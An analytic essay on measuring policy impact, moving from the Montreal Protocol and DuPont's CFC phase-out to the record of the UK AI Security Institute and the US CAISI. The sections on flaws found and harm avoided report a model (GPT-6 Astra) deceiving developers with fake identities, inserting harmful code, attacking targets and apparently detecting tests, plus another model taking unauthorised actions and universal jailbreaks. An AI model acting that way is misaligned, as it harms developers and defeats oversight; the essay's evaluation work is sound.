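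The behaviour of the chemical company DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, helps to distinguish between the explanations. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) covers its decisions in detail. DuPont wound down its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when international limits looked more likely. This timing is hard to explain if the company was moving away from CFCs for reasons of its own. It suggests that the prospect of regulation mattered, although DuPont may have been expecting American regulation as well as a treaty.

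New scientific evidence explains the timing of DuPont's later decision to stop making CFCs better than the treaty does. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request from three US senators to end production. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The treaty was already six months old and required only a 50% cut. But it had made the phase-out much cheaper for DuPont by guaranteeing a market for substitutes.

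Murdoch and Sandler's study also covers only the first few years. It provides little evidence about the later phase-out, when the treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined and a fund helped developing countries pay for substitutes. The treaty could have had a small effect by 1989 and a large one by 2000.

People who credit the Montreal Protocol with saving the ozone layer often compare the outcome with a much worse world, in which nothing restrained the chemicals that destroy it. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. By 2065, about two-thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared. This is a good estimate of what could have happened with no restraint at all. But it overstates what the treaty added, because it also removes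 national laws, such as the 1978 American ban on CFCs in most spray cans, and any cuts that companies would have made for their own reasons.

The score depends heavily on this choice. Suppose, using invented figures, that CFC production was 100 in 1986 and 10 in 1998, and that the best attainable level was 0. If production without the treaty would have grown by 3% a year, it would have reached 143 by 1998, and the treaty's score is 0.93. If national laws and voluntary cuts would have reduced production to 30 without the treaty, the score is 0.67. If they would have reduced it to 12, the score is 0.17. Records of what companies and governments planned before they expected a treaty might settle the disagreement, but better data on actual production would not.

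### The record of the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute aims to reduce harm in four steps. Developers give it access to their models, its staff find flaws, developers fix them, and people avoid harm that those flaws would have caused. If any step fails, the later benefits are lost, so each step is worth checking separately.

#### Access to models

From the start, the institute depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. Several leading companies agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 that governments should be able to test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had not given the institute access before release. Access had improved by the end of 2024, by which time the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra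 lists the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute had tested over 30 models. Testing is an output, meaning something the institute does, whereas an outcome is a change in the world, such as a safer model or fewer successful attacks. The number of models tested shows that many developers cooperated, but it would be the same if they had ignored every finding.

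#### Flaws found

The institute reported in 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

Its tests of GPT-6 Astra, published on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, found a different kind of problem. Jackson reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, creating fake identities to deceive software developers and adding harmful code to shared projects. It did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the team that tests models' alignment, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

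#### Flaws fixed

The best evidence for this step comes from developers. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic described similar changes to its own safeguards. These statements are strong evidence that the institute's findings led to some fixes, because they link particular reports to particular changes. But both companies had reasons to praise a government partner, and neither showed that its own staff would have missed the flaws.

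The institute also measured progress in safeguards. Its testers needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The safeguards improved, but this does not show how much the institute contributed, because developers were also strengthening their biological safeguards under their own frameworks at the time. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to know when developers planned each safeguard and when they received the institute's reports.

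Finding a problem does not always stop a release. According to The Next Web's report on the simulated attacks, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test, so the released product may have been less dangerous than the results suggest. OpenAI may also have changed something in response without saying so. But the institute had no power to block the release and could only publish its findings. Jackson's main complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was similar. He thought OpenAI had made the right decision, but that no private company should make it.

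#### Harm avoided

An institute can get many flaws fixed and still prevent few attacks. Suppose it reports 12 serious flaws and developers fix eight, five of which they would have found themselves before anyone exploited them. The institute then made a difference to three. If each of those three had a 10% chance of leading to a serious attack, the institute prevented 0.3 attacks on average. That could easily justify its cost if an attack would kill thousands of people. But readers of an annual report that listed only the 12 flaws could think the institute had prevented far more.

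An evaluator would also have to subtract any harm the testing caused. In 2026, for instance, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests.

The institute has published test results, research and progress reports, but there appears to be no formal public evaluation of its effect on harm. It could start by logging every flaw it reports, with the date of the report, whether the developer already knew, and the date of any fix. It could also run a small experiment. If it can test only half of a developer's safeguards in depth, it could choose that half at random and send the developer its findings. Some months later, a separate team could try to defeat all the safeguards. If the tested safeguards had become harder to defeat than the others, the institute's work would be the likely reason. This would measure improvements in safeguards, which are closer to harm avoided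 than a count of models tested.

### The American counterpart under different politics

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the government's standards agency. It had a similar purpose to the British one and also relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Congress initially gave it about $10 million, much less than the £100 million Britain had committed to the taskforce that became its institute.

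American and British politics soon diverged. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had given the American institute much of its work, and its first director left the next month. In June the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis in its mission on national security and American competitiveness. Britain also changed government, in July 2024, but the new ministers kept the institute and changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025. Part of the shift towards security therefore came from political conditions that both countries shared.

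After the American body was renamed CAISI, it still found flaws and got them fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day. So a voluntary testing arrangement can survive a change of president, at least when developers benefit directly, as OpenAI does from fixing a flaw that lets criminals take over its customers' accounts. It is less clear that the arrangement would work as well when a fix would delay a profitable release.

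Companies sell the same models in Britain and the United States, so comparing harm in the two countries would reveal little about either institute. It would be better to compare what each institute adds to the other's work. Suppose both test the same model separately. The British institute finds 12 flaws, the American one finds 10, and six appear on both lists. Of the 16 distinct flaws, six would have gone unreported without the British institute and four without the American one.

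The British institute has so far worked under fairly favourable conditions, with steady political support and developers who mostly want to cooperate. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare if a leading developer refused it access.
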